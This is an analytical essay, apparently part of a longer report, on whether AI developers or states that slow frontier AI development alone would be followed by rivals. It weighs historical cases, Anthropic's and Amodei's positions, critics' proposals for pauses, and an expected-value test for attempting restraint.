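The central estimates now run from 10% to 55%, before allowing for the small number of cases. The lower figures seem more plausible for this question, because rivals cannot respond to delays they don't know about, and pauses that a rival matches tend to be reported.

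The table contains fewer than fourteen independent cases. Six of the decisions belong to the rivalry between Washington and Moscow, and five come from technology companies that compete with each other and hire each other's staff. If the outcomes within each rivalry have a correlation of 0.5, the fourteen decisions provide about as much information as five independent cases. The range for all fourteen would then be nearly as wide as the range for the four high-value decisions.

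### Whether the past is a guide to AI

A reference class is useful only if its members resemble the new case in ways that affect the outcome, and perhaps no past technology resembles AI closely enough. AI largely lacks the three features that Maas, in Verfassungsblog, credited with helping past unilateral restraint: long development without profits, a single owner and public aversion. The first two are even weaker for AI now than when he wrote in 2022. Developers earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models that are steps towards more powerful ones, and several companies in at least two countries are close to the frontier. Public aversion may be growing. In September 2026 a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked all the leading laboratories to jointly negotiate an agreement on pace that third parties could verify. One letter does not show what the public thinks,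 but there was little reason to write such a letter in 2022.

The number of rivals also matters. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control was easier in the Cold War because only two superpowers had to agree. If a company has three close rivals and each has a 31% chance of following, independently of the others, the chance that all three follow is 3%. In practice, their decisions would affect each other. The last rival might find it harder to refuse once the others had stopped, or more tempting to continue because it would have the market to itself. In 2022, OpenAI launched a chatbot while Google and Anthropic were withholding theirs.

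Restraint may also have to meet a higher standard to succeed with AI. AI Impacts notes that the dangers of most past technologies grew with the amount that people built. Someone worried about nuclear waste would think two power plants about twice as bad as one, so halving the number of plants would help. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, restraint by most developers might achieve very little. If a rival matched another's restraint three times out of four, that would count as a success in the history of nuclear power but could still be a disaster with AI.

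Jeffrey Heninger gives the strongest grounds for optimism in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, where he argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing existing technology from spreading. Most new work in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, the work usually does not move abroad. Copying is much easier because the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. Heninger says that about ten countries have nuclear weapons but that only the United States and France developed them independently.

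If Heninger is right, a leader that stops could slow everyone, because its followers would have nothing new to copy. This works best when the leader is far ahead. No American AI company is, so if one stopped, the others could probably continue without its example. Lamberth and Scharre also report that open versions of GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, so restricting access to a model does not keep it exclusive for long.

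Heninger's examples support regulation more than they support slowing alone. Most are pauses that held worldwide for about 50 years, and laws, review boards or scientific norms enforced many of them. He thinks regulators could do something similar with AI because several stages of its supply chain depend on one or a few companies, and training a leading model takes a lot of expensive, trackable hardware. He acknowledges that AI research is easier to do remotely than research on other new technologies, and that a finished model is easy to send anywhere.

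### Conditions that can change

A base rate describes outcomes under past conditions, and some of those conditions can change. If independent inspectors could confirm that rivals had stopped, AI would no longer resemble the cases that pass the secrecy test. Amodei's September plan begins with such a step, in which each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.

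Companies can also make their restraint conditional. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes commitments that similarly depend on competitors. Such an offer restrains nobody until someone accepts it, so it is not yet unilateral restraint. The offer could still reassure a hesitant rival that it would not be stopping alone.

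The fourteen decisions are only weak evidence on whether conditions help. Five came with an explicit condition or an offer to talk: the British cut, both pauses in nuclear testing, the anti-satellite pledge and the Russian missile moratorium. Rivals followed in two of those five cases, compared with two of the other nine. Moving a single case from one group to the other could erase the difference.

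Coordination also raises a legal problem. Lawfare discusses whether competing laboratories can legally agree to pause together, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A company acting alone doesn't face this problem, which is one of the few practical advantages of unilateral restraint.

### The argument in 2026 about slowing alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off slowing down together but each has a reason to continue whatever the others do. Anthropic's public position fits that description. *When AI builds itself* says that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would change who leads without starting the missing wider discussion. Version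 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy adds that if one developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

The same reasoning led Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". So the promise ended before anyone could find out what rivals would do if Anthropic made a real sacrifice to keep it.

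Amodei opposes a general pause as well as a lone one. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Instead of a pause, he wants legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

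Such a law would require American rivals to follow, so there would be no need to guess whether they would. But because it would not bind China, a law that slowed American companies would be unilateral restraint by the United States, and the question would become whether other governments would follow. The historical record fits that question better, because states made most of the fourteen decisions.

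Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to go much further. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Their plan limits the harm from being ignored, because the pause ends if nobody responds. But the government would have to judge when talks had failed, and it might find resuming politically hard or be tempted to resume too soon.

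Other critics doubt that Amodei's proposed measures are large enough. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals would not delay AI by that long, because during each waiting period researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström thinks the companies need to stop, not just slow down, because a catastrophe may be close.

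Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind Amodei's proposals. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will prompt others to improve theirs. Mowshowitz replies that a company that races to set an example also encourages others to race, and he considers Anthropic's standards far too low to justify the extra speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit whichever was ahead, so competitors have a reason to distrust the proposal even if it is right.

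Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard's more radical suggestion that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard says the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But the other laboratories could use the model to overtake the leader, and the frontier would then advance unless each new leader accepted the same rule. Howard does not want to slow AI down and offers the idea as a challenge to those who say they do.

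*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, posted in 2026, makes the most direct case for a pause by one company. It proposes that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, move all its resources to safety, let outsiders verify that it has done so, and ask other developers to join. It argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under great pressure because their leaders have said they would stop if others did, and that Chinese developers would be unlikely to catch up much in that time. It also argues that apparent sacrifices, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, have helped the company more than they hurt it.

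That last point is weak because, as one commenter replied, refusing one contract is a much smaller sacrifice than halting all work on better models. Others argued that a pause would be more persuasive later, when more researchers are worried, and that Anthropic can do more for a global agreement if it keeps its market share, staff and influence with governments. Rival leaders' past statements are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because nobody has yet asked those leaders to honour them.

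### When a low chance is worth taking

Even if rivals are unlikely to follow, slowing down can be worthwhile when it costs little compared with what success would bring. Ignoring any benefit from restraint that nobody follows, an actor should try when

chance that rivals follow × benefit if they do > cost of trying

At a 10% chance, the benefit has to be more than ten times the downside, and at 30% it has to be a little over three times. Someone who thinks a joint slowdown would noticeably lower the risk of a global catastrophe will find that a delay of a few weeks easily meets this condition. The same person might still reject a pause of several years, because the downside grows with every month that rivals continue and includes any danger added by a less careful company taking the lead.

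Timing complicates the calculation. One commenter on the proposal for a three-month pause said a company can make this move only once. Suppose a pause would have a 10% chance of success now and a 25% chance next year. If Anthropic has only one attempt, it should wait unless it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that next year will be too late.

An actor may have more than one chance to get others to reciprocate its restraint. The United States did not reciprocate Gorbachev's first halt to nuclear testing, but it did reciprocate his second, which began in 1991.
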